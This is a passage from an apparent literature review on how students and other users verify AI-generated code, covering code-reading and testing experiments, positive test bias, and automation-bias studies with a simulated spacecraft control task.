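Logs and self-reports also cover different acts. A log records a run even if the student barely looked at the output, and it misses a fault the student found by carefully tracing the code without running it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that their logs do not reveal what learners were thinking, and they recommend think-aloud and eye-tracking studies. Survey results depend heavily on how people use words like "tested". *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) counted "I tested it" in scientists' written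 answers as simply running the code, unless the person mentioned a set of tests.

Students may also misremember what they do or describe what they think they should do. In *Observing Without Doing*, Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 14 students at the University of Southern California and then recorded their screens during three programming tasks, which let them compare claims with behaviour. When asked how they verify AI-generated code, the students most often said that they run and test it. 43% said they used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program to find errors, but none of them used one during the tasks. Many also said they turned to a model only after trying other things, but the recordings showed most of them doing so immediately after a compilation error.

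These mismatches concern debugging, and Hak and colleagues do not report a similar comparison for running generated code. A student might also use a debugger on a long assignment but see no need for one in a short session. Still, the recordings are a good reason not to treat "I always test it" as a measure of how often a student tests code.

The run rate is becoming less informative with newer tools. Geng and colleagues observed 19 students who had an hour to build a budgeting website with Replit, a service that writes the application and shows a working preview beside the chat. Replit hides the code by default, so trying the preview is the natural next step. Of the students' 1,164 interactions with the preview, 1,067 were ordinary uses of the site, such as filling in a form with typical values. Only 26 tested an unusual case, such as a negative amount or an empty field, and nobody wrote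 a unit test.

Running the program was no longer much of a decision for these students, but they differed in whether they gave it an input that could reveal a fault. They seldom tried unusual inputs, and nine of the 19 never did. This may be because many were still fixing bugs in the basic features.

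## Whether beginners can tell faulty code by reading it

The students who built websites with Replit hardly saw the code. The Auckland platform displayed it, so students could read a program before deciding whether to run it. Choosing this way helps only if they can tell a faulty program from a correct one by reading it.

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested beginners' reading directly in *"I Would Have Written My Code Differently"*. They recruited 32 students at Northeastern University who had finished one introductory course, taught in Python, and no later programming course. Each student completed five tasks, for a total of 160. The code came from Code Llama, a model Meta released in 2023, and was faulty in half of the tasks.

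### Predicting the output without running the code

In the first part of each task, students read a description of a function, with some examples, and wrote down what it should return for three new inputs. They then saw the generated code with the same three inputs in a different order, and wrote down what they thought the code would return, or ERROR if they thought it would crash. They could not run the code. The researchers had told them that the code might contain bugs and that the point of the study was to find them.

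A student passed a part only by getting all three predictions right. Students passed the description part in 59.3% of tasks and the code part in 32.5%. The gap remains if each prediction counts separately, with about 81% right for the descriptions and about 46% for the code.

| | Passed the code part | Failed the code part |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the description part (95 tasks) | 40 | 55 |
| Failed the description part (65 tasks) | 12 | 53 |

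Students who misunderstood the task rarely predicted the code correctly. Even those who knew exactly what the function should do predicted the code incorrectly more often than not.

Zi and colleagues also found that students did much worse on faulty code than on correct code (t = 6.2). If there were 80 tasks of each kind, each scored pass or fail, students passed a little over half of those with correct code and about one in eight of those with faulty code.

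The paper's example, a function called `reverseWords`, helps to explain why the difference is so large. Given `["cab", "abd"]`, the correct version spells each word backwards and returns `["bac", "dba"]`, while the faulty version returns the list unchanged. Given `["aa", "bb"]`, both versions return `["aa", "bb"]`, because these words read the same in either direction.

The success rate on faulty code is the better guide to how well these students could read code, because a student given the correct version can pass without reading it. If they repeat the answers they gave for the description, they get both inputs right. A student who does the same with the faulty version gets `["aa", "bb"]` right but `["cab", "abd"]` wrong. To pass with the faulty version, they have to work out what the code does to at least one input that exposes the fault.

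### Automation bias, unfamiliar Python or weak tracing

When the code did not do what its description said, 29 of the 32 students gave the same output for both at least once. Zi and colleagues suggest that automation bias led students to believe the code was correct, and so to reason about the function they expected instead of the one they were shown. Only three students said afterwards that they had assumed the code would work as described, but someone who makes that assumption may well not notice it.

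The figure of 29 is less decisive than it sounds, because each student made 15 predictions about code and needed only one match to be counted. As the paper words it, the count could even include a student who misread the description and then repeated the mistake when making a prediction about a correct program.

A bigger difficulty is that repeating the earlier answer is also a sensible guess for a student who cannot follow the code. Students had to enter something, half of the programs were correct, and a faulty one could still give the intended output for some inputs. A student might be able to trace one program in eight and otherwise repeat their answers for the description, which are all right 59% of the time. This student would pass about 64% of the tasks with correct code and 12.5% of those with faulty code. That gap is even wider than the one estimated above, and it could arise without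 any trust in the model.

The students' comments suggest that many could not follow some of the code. Eighteen mentioned Python features they did not know, such as list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line. Thirteen did not know a library function that the code used. One had never seen `word[::-1]`, which spells a word backwards. Someone who doesn't know that expression can't tell by reading whether a function that uses it reverses anything.

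This was also true of Codex. The descriptions came from an earlier experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues asked 120 beginners to write prompts for Codex. *Comprehension of LLM-Generated Code*, UC San Diego lecture slides on the two studies, lists several constructs in the Codex output unfamiliar to those students, including `lambda` and `map`.

Unfamiliar style can also make students suspicious of code for the wrong reason. One student in the Northeastern study saw a function that called itself, a standard technique called recursion. The student thought this was wrong, partly because it was "not how I write my code", and predicted an error for every input. A student who chose what to run on this basis could easily reject a working program.

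Style cannot be the whole explanation, though. Twenty-three students commented that code was easy to read and 16 that it was hard, and some said both about different tasks. Zi and colleagues found no clear effect of code complexity or of comments, although a study of this size could have missed one. People's own explanations on this point also call for some caution. In the experiment reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers understood generated code less well than their own. Eight of them, mostly the less experienced ones, said this was because it differed from the code they had expected. As support, they mentioned a different piece of code that they had found easier to understand, but an AI model had written that code too.

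Nineteen of the Northeastern students said they traced the code step by step, so they were evidently trying to read it, but they often failed. Seven had trouble with basic concepts, and in 25 of the 160 tasks students blamed a failure on their own carelessness.

Students' difficulty tracing code, made worse by unfamiliar Python, could explain most of these results even if automation bias played little part. There are still signs of misplaced trust. One student noticed an inconsistency and concluded that the example in the task was wrong, when the error was in the code. But the experiment cannot show how much trust contributed to the results.

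A follow-up could show some students the faulty code without a description. Students who cannot trace code would do as badly as before, while those whose expectations had misled them should improve. Researchers could also give students a reason to be suspicious, as *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) did by priming and paying people to distrust the AI. But its participants judged explanations of code, so the approach would still need to be tested on students reading the code itself.

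### Noticing a fault without being able to trace it

Half of the students (16) described cases where they thought a program was wrong but could not predict its output. Ten of them could say exactly where the code departed from the description. The other six could tell there was a bug but could not relate it to what the function was supposed to do.

These students failed the task in the experiment, but in ordinary use they would have caught the fault, or at least had a good reason to run the program before relying on it. The 32.5% therefore doesn't measure how often students detect faults. Students may well notice more faults than they can trace, and they may also suspect correct programs, as the student who objected to recursion perhaps did. To measure either, the researchers would have had to ask students whether each program was correct. The San Diego slides include a similar doubt about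 the method, that it is "not clear what the gold standard is here".

The study is also limited because it covered a small group at one university, where the course discouraged students from using models. Code Llama is far behind the models of late 2026, whose remaining faults may be harder to see.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) found relatively little work on how well people understand generated code. The closest later study had more experienced participants and, unlike the original, asked them to judge whether the code was faulty.

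### Verdicts from more experienced readers

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had 86 Python programmers judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with one assertion. They were to assume the functions were correct and decide by reading whether each assertion described its function's behaviour accurately.

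The participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so they could not use it to tell which judgements to doubt.

One of the functions returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. An incorrect assertion for it looks plausible and holds for many inputs, but it fails when the first list is `[1, 1, 2]` and the second is `[1, 4]`. The function correctly returns `[1]`, while the assertion requires `[1, 1]`. A reader who doesn't think of a list with a repeated number is unlikely to notice the problem. When ten other programmers talked through their reasoning, they often compared the parts of an assertion with the documentation one at a time, which may be why they missed mistakes like this.

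These rates allow a rough estimate of how well reading filters out faulty code. They come from single assertions, so they may not carry over to whole programs. If they did, someone who read 100 programs, 20 of them faulty, would accept about 59 correct programs and 10 faulty ones. Using only the accepted programs would lower the faulty share from 20% to about 15%, but would also mean discarding 21 correct programs.

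The same reading works better for deciding which programs to check further. The reader would mark about 31 programs as suspect, and about 10 of those would be faulty, compared with about six in a random selection of 31. So even poor reading can help direct checks toward faulty programs, provided the person then runs the suspect programs instead of the ones that looked fine.

Chatbots usually explain the code they write, but explanations did not help overall in this experiment. Poor explanations lowered accuracy compared with good ones, and they raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25.

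### Students who overrate their understanding

Beginners who know they don't understand a program can run it or ask someone. Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) found in *The Widening Gap* that struggling students often didn't realize they hadn't understood. The researchers watched 21 students in an introductory C++ course at a small US university solve one problem with Copilot and ChatGPT available. The program had to read a series of whole numbers and report whether more of them were positive or negative. Students thought aloud as they worked, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

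Twenty of the 21 students finished within the 35 minutes, with a program that passed the automatic tests, but about half struggled. Many of those who struggled thought they had done better than they had, which Prather and colleagues call an "illusion of competence".

One student, who had described using ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver", asked it for instructions without the full answer. ChatGPT returned six steps, followed by a complete program. The student read the first step, scrolled down to the code and copied it. The program printed how many numbers were positive and how many were negative, but not which group was larger. The student ran it, saw that the output did not match the example, and tried to fix the wording of the printed lines. The student also asked the researcher how a loop stops. After two more rounds of help from ChatGPT, the program passed every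 test.

Some students sometimes caught faulty code by reading it. Copilot suggested a loop to one student that would have summed the numbers, which the problem did not call for. The student read it carefully and rejected it. Another student accepted a similar suggestion and then declared the variable it needed. But the student who had rejected the loop later got stuck and built a solution from ChatGPT's code. In the interview, this student said that ChatGPT had helped to "validate" their own problem solving, but the recording showed that it had supplied the solution.

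Prather and colleagues also report that students with difficulties accepted more of Copilot's suggestions, 34.1% on average against 24.5% for the others. These averages appear to count the student who did not finish, and who had five separate difficulties, among those without any. Moving that student to the right group changes the averages to 32.5% and 25.1%. The medians are closer, at 31% and 28%, because three students with very high rates raise the average. So acceptance rates are weak evidence that struggling students were less discriminating, and the individual sessions are more convincing.

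The finding that students had an illusion of competence also depends on the researchers' interpretation. They compared what students said with what the recordings showed, and did not ask students to predict their score on a test of understanding. The students were not all pleased with themselves throughout, since the one who spoke of validation had said "I am a failure" halfway through. A student whose program has just passed every test also has some reason to think the work went well. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends asking students to trace code, locate a defect or adapt the program afterwards, because a working submission does not show that they can do these things.

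Studies that measured confidence and skill separately have found similar mismatches. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) compared three kinds of support in a second programming course. Generative AI raised students' confidence in their learning more than one of the alternatives did, but it led to the worst quiz results. *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025) found that students' confidence in using AI to learn did not match their measured ability to do so. Neither study asked students to find faults in code, so they are better evidence of a general mismatch between confidence and skill than of how well students check code.

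Developers seem to judge their understanding better, at least on average. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, they rated their understanding of generated code lower than their understanding of code they had written, and their measured understanding was also lower. But Kaufman and Murali's programmers were as confident about the assertions they misjudged most often as about the rest. Someone can know that they generally understand generated code less well and still not know which piece of it to run.

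## Whether the tests students write expose faults

A person who cannot judge a program by reading it can still run it. On the Auckland platform, every run came with the teacher's inputs and correct answers, but outside a course the person usually has to supply both. The detection rate of such a run, *d*, is then roughly the probability that at least one of the chosen inputs makes the program give a wrong answer, multiplied by the probability that the person recognises the answer as wrong.

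### A class that wrote nearly the same tests

In *Do student programmers all tend to write the same software tests?* (2014), Stephen Edwards and Zalia Shams studied how many faults students' tests can catch. They used 101 programs from a data structures assignment in a second programming course. Each student built a queue, a list that releases items in the order they arrived, once with an array and once with linked records. Students also had to test their own program, and part of their grade depended on branch coverage, the share of the possible outcomes of a program's conditions that the tests exercise.

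*How do students test software units?* (Bijlsma, Doorn and colleagues, 2021) describes how Edwards and Shams measured whether students' tests detect faults. Edwards and Shams combined all the students' tests with the reference tests for the assignment and ran them all against every program. This gave them an approximate count of the faults in the class's programs, and they then checked which of these each student's tests detected. On average, a student's tests reached 95.4% branch coverage on the student's own program but detected only 13.6% of the faults in the class's programs.

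About 90% of the students had written very similar tests. Wrenn and Krishnamurthi (2019) report in *Executable Examples for Programming Problem Comprehension* that 89% of the class wrote exactly 21 test cases, and only one student wrote more. Most tests covered the "happy path", the ordinary use a program is built for. A second student's tests would therefore have added little to the first's.

The 13.6% counts distinct faults, not faulty programs, so it is not an estimate of *d*. Suppose a class makes ten different mistakes, one of which occurs in 60 programs and the other nine in one program each. Tests that catch only the common mistake detect 10% of the faults but flag 60 of the 69 faulty programs, or 87%. However, the count omits any fault that no test in the collection exposed, which makes the 13.6% somewhat too high.

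### How a fault survives full coverage

Suppose a student asks a model for a function that counts the negative numbers in an array and gets this:

```c
int foo(int numbers[], int length) {
    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++) {
        if (numbers[i] <= 0) {
            count++;
        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

The condition should be `< 0`. As written, the function also counts zeros. The student tries three typical arrays, and the function gives the right answer for all three. Only the last input in the table exposes the fault.

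| Input | Right answer | Answer from the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, 4, −5 | 2 | 2 |
| −2, −7, −9 | 3 | 3 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, −4, 6 | 1 | 2 |

The first array alone reaches 100% branch coverage, because the condition is true for some of its numbers and false for others. Coverage shows that the tests ran the condition, but not that the condition is right for numbers the student didn't try. The typical arrays can still expose other faults. If the loop started at the second number, for example, the code would return the wrong answer, 2, for the second array.

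Choosing numbers at random may help, depending on their range. If the student draws three arrays of four whole numbers between −9 and 9, the chance that at least one contains a zero is about 48%. With numbers between −100 and 100, it falls to about 6%.

Coverage helps even less when the fault is an omission. If a student's queue has no code for removing an item from an empty queue, it has no branch for that case, so tests can exercise every branch without trying it. A student who forgot the case while programming may well forget it again while testing. The students in this course also measured coverage on their own programs, so a score of 95.4% was little evidence that their tests would catch mistakes only their classmates had made.

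The weak link between coverage and fault detection also appears in larger collections of student work. Edwards and Shams found no strong correlation between the two in *Comparing test quality measures for assessing student-written tests* (2014). Shams reached the same conclusion in a dissertation, *Automated Assessment of Student-written Tests Based on Defect-detection Capability* (2015), using more than 36,500 known errors and almost two million test runs. Part of the reason could be that coverage scores vary too little to predict much if nearly everyone scores highly. In both works, the best predictor of how many faults a student's tests would reveal was how those tests performed against other students' programs.

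### Positive test bias

People with more experience also tend to choose inputs that should work, aiming to confirm that the software works. This habit is called positive test bias. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) describes two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software against a specification. Participants tended to test only the functions and features in the specification.

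*Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005), a 1993 review that went online in 2005, reports about four positive tests for every test that challenged the program. It also reports that skilled computer scientists who had no specification made one up, and then showed the same bias when testing against it.

Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification, and whether the program contained errors. Positive test bias was strong in every condition, though somewhat weaker among more expert testers and with more complete specifications. Errors in the program sometimes made it stronger. In a second study, testers talked aloud as they worked, and their ideas about what to test came mainly from the specification.

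That would explain why a fuller specification helps, since someone who tests only what the specification mentions will test more if it mentions more. With generated code, the specification is often a prompt of one or two sentences. "Count the negative numbers in an array" does not mention zeros or empty arrays, so someone who takes test ideas from the prompt will probably not try either. The model also had no instructions for these cases when it generated the code, so mistakes are likely to occur in the cases that person tests least.

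A positive test is still a sensible first test, since it will catch a program that gets the main task wrong. It becomes less useful as models improve, if the faults that remain are mostly in unusual cases. *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD* (Causevic, Shukla and colleagues, 2013) reports an industrial experiment in which 29% of the tests were negative, meaning that they tried something the specification did not cover. These revealed 71% of all the defects that the tests found. Negative tests therefore found about six times as many defects per test as positive ones. If the programmers had already fixed whatever their positive tests exposed, the comparison would favour negative tests, so the ratio may be smaller for untested code.

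### Students testing code they did not write

Bijlsma and colleagues gave four short exercises to 31 first-year computer science students who could program but had never had a lesson on testing. Three of the exercises included code, and in two of those the code was faulty. The students had to write test cases on paper, say whether the code was correct, and, if they thought it wasn't, give an input that made it fail.

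One function was supposed to return the length of the longest run of days with temperatures below zero. Its counter started at −1 instead of 0, so the count was one too low for a run that began on the first day. For the temperatures −1, −1, 0, 1, it returned 1 instead of 2. Eleven students gave only one test, such as an array with at least one temperature below zero. Of the 22 students who judged whether the function was correct, 11 thought it was. Only seven students gave an input that showed the function was wrong.

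The researchers describe this function as having one error, but the code they print has a second. The function updates the longest run only when it reaches a day without frost, so it never counts a run that lasts until the final day. For 1, −1, −1 it returns 0 instead of 2. This error is easy to miss when reading the code, but any array that ends with its longest run of frost exposes it.

Students mostly based their tests on the code. They read it, and if they saw a mistake, they wrote a test for that mistake and moved on to the next exercise. Such a test can confirm a suspicion, but it can't catch a fault that the student overlooked while reading. When one exercise provided only a description, some students had to imagine the code before they could think of a test. Of 23 students, 13 called the one correct program faulty.

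The setting may have made these students look worse than they are. They spent less than seven minutes on each exercise on average, had no computer, and had nothing to gain from being thorough. One told the interviewers that longer test cases would have been "too much effort" on paper. Another suggested a test with random numbers, but did not say what the function should return for them. That student would have had trouble on a computer too, because they would have had no expected answer to compare with the function's output.

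In *BugSpotter*, Pădurean, Denny and Singla (2024) told students that the code was faulty and asked for an input that exposed the fault, along with the wrong output and the right one. In the introductory C course at Auckland, 741 students each received three faulty functions, some written by an instructor and some by OpenAI models asked to make the kinds of mistakes students make. On the AI-written functions, students succeeded 67.2%, 40.5% and 39.2% of the time, depending on the problem. They did slightly better on the instructor's functions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

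In one of the published examples, the function should print the average rainfall from a list that ends with −999, ignoring other negative values, or "no rain" if there is nothing to average. The faulty version doesn't check whether there is anything to average, so it divides by zero when there isn't. The student entered 1, 2, 3, −999, for which both the faulty and the correct version print 2.00. Entering −999 alone would have exposed the fault. As printed, the code also drops the fraction when it divides. The student's test missed this because the average was a whole number, but 1, 2, −999 would have exposed it, because the function prints 1.00 instead of 1.50.

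These success rates don't translate directly into a detection rate. Students had the advantage of knowing that there was a fault, but they also had to predict the wrong output, which anyone who can run the program can see. In another published example, the student predicted the right output but not the wrong one, and so failed the exercise.

Students can also ask a model to write the tests. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), students who did this with ChatGPT complained most often about quality, for instance that the tests missed edge cases or did not fit the requirements well. Some also felt less accountable for tests they had not written and were more inclined to accept them without much thought. If they accept them, both the program and the expected results it is tested against may come from the same model.

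### Writing the expected result first

Writing down the expected result before running a program gives a person something to compare the output with. But if they have misunderstood the task, their expected result will be wrong in the same way as their code, and the test will pass. Wrenn and Krishnamurthi built Examplar to deal with this problem. Students write inputs with expected results, and Examplar runs these examples against the teacher's correct programs and several faulty ones, without needing any code from the student. If a correct program fails an example, the example is wrong. If a faulty program passes them all, the student needs more examples.

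Their example is a function for the median, the middle value of a list. A student writes that the median of 1 is 1, that the median of 1, 2, 3 is 2, and that the median of 2, 4, 3, 1 is 2.5. All three answers are right, but the mean of each list is the same as its median, so a program that computes the mean by mistake would pass, much as the faulty `reverseWords` did on words that read the same backwards. Changing the 3 in the second list to 9 would expose the fault, because the median stays at 2 and the mean becomes 4.

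Wrenn and Krishnamurthi introduced Examplar in an accelerated introductory course at a selective American university in 2018 and compared the students' final tests with those from the previous year. The share of test collections that rejected a correct program or failed to run fell from 30.3% to 6.7%. The share of faulty programs that the tests caught was already high and rose only from 89.2% to 91.0%. The share of students' own programs that were correct rose from 63.2% to 68.2%, an increase that could be due to chance.

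The 90% is much higher than the 13.6% that Edwards and Shams found. These students wrote 39 tests on average, and most had programmed before. The teachers had also chosen the faulty programs, whereas Edwards and Shams counted every mistake they could find in a class's work. The improvement also does not show that writing examples first is better, because students could use Examplar whenever they liked. About a third of them answered a survey, and those students reported using it more after finishing their program than before starting.

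The clearest evidence on how the order of coding and testing affects fault detection comes from tests that AI models wrote. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and chose faults that were hard to expose. Tests that a model wrote from the task description, independently of the faulty code, detected 25% of the faults. Tests it wrote after producing the code detected about 14%. These later tests often missed faults because they treated the program's wrong behaviour as correct. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

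People might be affected in a similar way. In Bijlsma and colleagues' study, the students who worked out what a function should do by reading its code had no independent standard to judge it by. But a model that has just written a program is in a different position from a student who has just received one, so the size of the effect may differ for students.

The Northeastern students in Zi and colleagues' experiment wrote their expected results before they saw any code. If they had been able to run the code, a correct expected result would have exposed a fault whenever the input triggered it. But they got all three expected results right in only 59% of tasks, so in the other 41% a correct program would have looked faulty on at least one input. This is a drawback, though a student who rereads the description to resolve the mismatch may find their own mistake.

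*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes an assistant that asks about a test before showing any code. The person says whether the test should pass, and the assistant removes any of five code suggestions that conflict with the answer and shows the rest. Answering correctly leaves the person with fewer faulty programs to judge, but a mistake can remove the correct ones. If people choose better with such an assistant, it could be because they thought about the right behaviour first or because they had fewer faulty programs to choose from.

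No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have separated these effects in students. Researchers could give all students the same task and faulty program, and have half of them write three inputs with expected results before seeing the code and half afterwards. They would need to score the inputs separately from the expected results. Writing first might well keep a student from copying the program's mistake into the expected result, but it would not necessarily lead the student to try zero as an input.

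## Experiments on how operators verify automated advice

It is hard to tell from the logs of student runs how thorough each check was, and nobody has a list of everything a reader must look at to be sure of a function. Thoroughness is easier to measure in a control room. If an automated system reports a blocked oxygen valve, an engineer can list the gauges that would confirm or refute the diagnosis, and a researcher can count how many of them the operator looked at. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran experiments of this kind more than a decade before students could ask a chatbot for code.

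### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of error

Researchers first described complacency in people who supervise an automated process. The usual example is a pilot who relies on the autopilot so heavily that they stop monitoring it. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about automation bias in the use of decision aids, which are machines that make recommendations.

Overreliance can lead operators to miss a problem when the machine raises no alarm (an omission error) or to follow the machine's wrong advice (a commission error). A student who submits a faulty function because a chatbot wrote it has made something like a commission error, while a programmer's overlooking a fault because no automatic test failed is closer to an omission error.

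A person can follow wrong advice without being complacent. They may have looked up all the evidence, seen that it contradicted the machine, and trusted the machine anyway. To tell this apart from a failure to look, researchers need a record of what the person looked at.

### A simulated spacecraft and a fallible aid

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulation in which participants supervise the life-support system of a spacecraft. When something breaks, an alarm goes off and an automated aid displays a diagnosis with suggestions for the repair. The participant can send the repair order at once, or first look at tank levels, flow rates and graphs. These readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on them and then appear for ten seconds, so the log contains every reading opened. Participants also have to record a value every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so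 they have to divide their time between checking and other work.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this simulation in 2008 with 24 participants. They measured complacency by what share of the information needed to verify a diagnosis a participant looked up before sending the repair order, with a lower share meaning more complacency. One group saw false diagnoses during training, while a comparison group was only warned that the aid could fail.

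In an experiment summarised in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants who had met false diagnoses from the aid verified later ones more thoroughly, though still not completely. After a run of correct advice, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it. These five had generally verified the aid's diagnoses too little.

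Incomplete checking did not always lead to an error, since a person who opens three of four necessary readings may well open the one that contradicts the diagnosis. The clearest benefit of the training was therefore that people checked more. Only five people followed the false diagnosis, so one could hardly tell from the experiment whether training also made that less common.

### Missed alarms in training

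The training with false diagnoses also seemed to have a narrow effect. Participants who had seen false diagnoses checked later ones more carefully, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) therefore tried the opposite kind of training in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the procedure, leaving 23 for analysis.

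All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. They then practised on ten faults. For one group, the aid missed two faults and correctly diagnosed the other eight, and the experimenter's feedback ensured that students noticed the misses. For the other group, the aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten. The main session lasted 100 minutes and had 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

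Students who had experienced missed alarms in training kept a closer watch while the aid reported no problem, opening an average of 19.1 readings a minute compared with 14.4 in the other group. When the aid missed the 10th fault, 18% of them failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the others. At the 13th fault the figures were 18% and 22%, so the second group seems to have learned about as much from a single missed alarm in the main session as the first group had learned from training.

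None of this carried over to the diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all participants followed the wrong one. Almost equal numbers came from each group. Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that people treat each function of a machine separately, and that training should include a failure of each one. The advice is sensible, but 23 people are too few to establish that missed alarms had no effect on how people treated diagnoses. The link between thorough checking and catching the error is also a correlation. Participants who understood the system better may have both opened more readings and spotted the error more easily.

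If the same specificity holds for code, a student whose generated program crashes may learn to run the next one but not to doubt its output. The same model produces both crashes and wrong output, but the student has experienced only a crash.

### People who looked up the right information and missed the fault

In later experiments, Manzey's group found that many people followed wrong advice after a complete check. They assigned 56 engineering students to four groups of 14. Three groups had versions of the aid that did progressively more of the repair work, and the fourth had no aid. The aided groups received 18 correct diagnoses before a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 aided students followed. The type of aid made no significant difference. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so people did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none.

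Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to show that it was wrong. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) examined this more closely in *Misuse of automation*, with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked the participant what the readings had been. Eleven participants had accepted the diagnosis.

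| Experiment | People given the wrong diagnosis | Followed it | Followed it after opening all the necessary readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | About 3 |
| Manzey and colleagues | 42 | 18 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 11 | 5 |

The share of people who followed the wrong diagnosis ranges from 12.5% to 74% across versions of a single task, so none of these figures is a general rate for how often people follow bad advice. In each experiment, some people followed the wrong diagnosis after opening everything they needed to check it. Across the three experiments, these people made up about four in ten of those who followed it.

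Of the five participants in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment who followed the aid although the readings they had checked contradicted it, four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower than normal. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. The researchers call this kind of failure "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that a person keeps up the routine of checking but stops paying attention to the results.

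The evidence for this is suggestive but comes from very few people. Answers given after a decision may also be unreliable, because a person who has just accepted a diagnosis might remember the readings as fitting it. Manzey and colleagues also have some evidence from behaviour. People in their experiment who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, while people who followed it spent the same time as usual. But the extra time could be a result of noticing the contradiction rather than the reason they noticed it.

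These results mean that people can check generated code often and still miss many of its errors. The participants who ran a program on a string with a tie and overlooked the wrong output had also made the right check. Some of the students who assumed that the code was right may likewise have read it without noticing its errors.

Experience of a failure helped here too. At the start of the session, the aid gave half of the 88 students one wrong diagnosis. Only two of these 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. Participants' trust in the aid recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they did not check less. In the groups that worked long enough to show this, participants with the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others opened 92.0%. This difference is small compared with the fourfold difference in how many followed the wrong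 diagnosis, so the early failure may also have made people more attentive to the readings they opened. With counts of only two and nine, however, the true ratio between the groups' rates of following it could be much smaller.

### How much checking is enough

So far, "complacent" has meant checking less than one could. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this usage in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Operators with several tasks cannot look at everything all the time, so they will miss some faults even if they divide their attention perfectly. They are complacent only if they check less often than is optimal, and a missed fault does not by itself prove that they did.

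A small calculation illustrates the point. Suppose an operator looks at a gauge once every *T* minutes. Each look costs *k*, because it takes the operator away from other work. Faults begin at random at a rate of *r* per minute, and each one costs *h* for every minute it goes unnoticed. A fault starts, on average, halfway between two looks, so the total cost per minute is

*k*/*T* + *rhT*/2.

Looking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when *T* = √(2*k*/(*rh*)). If each look costs 0.5, an unnoticed fault costs 1 per minute, and a fault occurs once every 100 minutes on average, the best interval between looks is 10 minutes.

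Now suppose that a researcher counts a fault as missed unless the operator finds it within four minutes.

| Interval between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Cost of unnoticed faults, per hour | Total per hour | Faults counted as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 20% |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 3 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 minutes | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 80% |

The operator who checks the gauge every 10 minutes misses 60% of the faults, but no other interval would give a better overall result. The operator who checks every five minutes misses far fewer but spends too much effort on checking. Only the operator who checks every 20 minutes is complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense, and we could not tell this from the miss rate alone.

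People usually have to choose whether to check a piece of generated code at all. Measured in time, a check is worthwhile if it takes less time than it is expected to save. The expected saving is the probability of a fault times the detection rate times the time needed to fix an accepted fault. Suppose a check takes two minutes and exposes half of all faults, and an accepted fault takes an hour to fix. If 20% of programs are faulty, a check saves six minutes on average, which is more than the two it takes. If 2% are faulty, it saves only 36 seconds and isn't worthwhile. Someone who stops checking at that point will accept every fault, but isn't being complacent. If a fault in payment software would take 25 hours to fix, though, a check saves 15 minutes on average even when only 2% of programs are faulty.

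A person can apply this rule only if they know roughly how often the code is faulty, and they have little chance to find out if they seldom check. Manzey and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which correct advice builds trust, trust reduces checking, and the lack of bad consequences encourages still less checking. In programming, a fault may cause trouble only weeks later, or only for someone else, so the person who accepted the code may at first have no reason to think they are checking too little.

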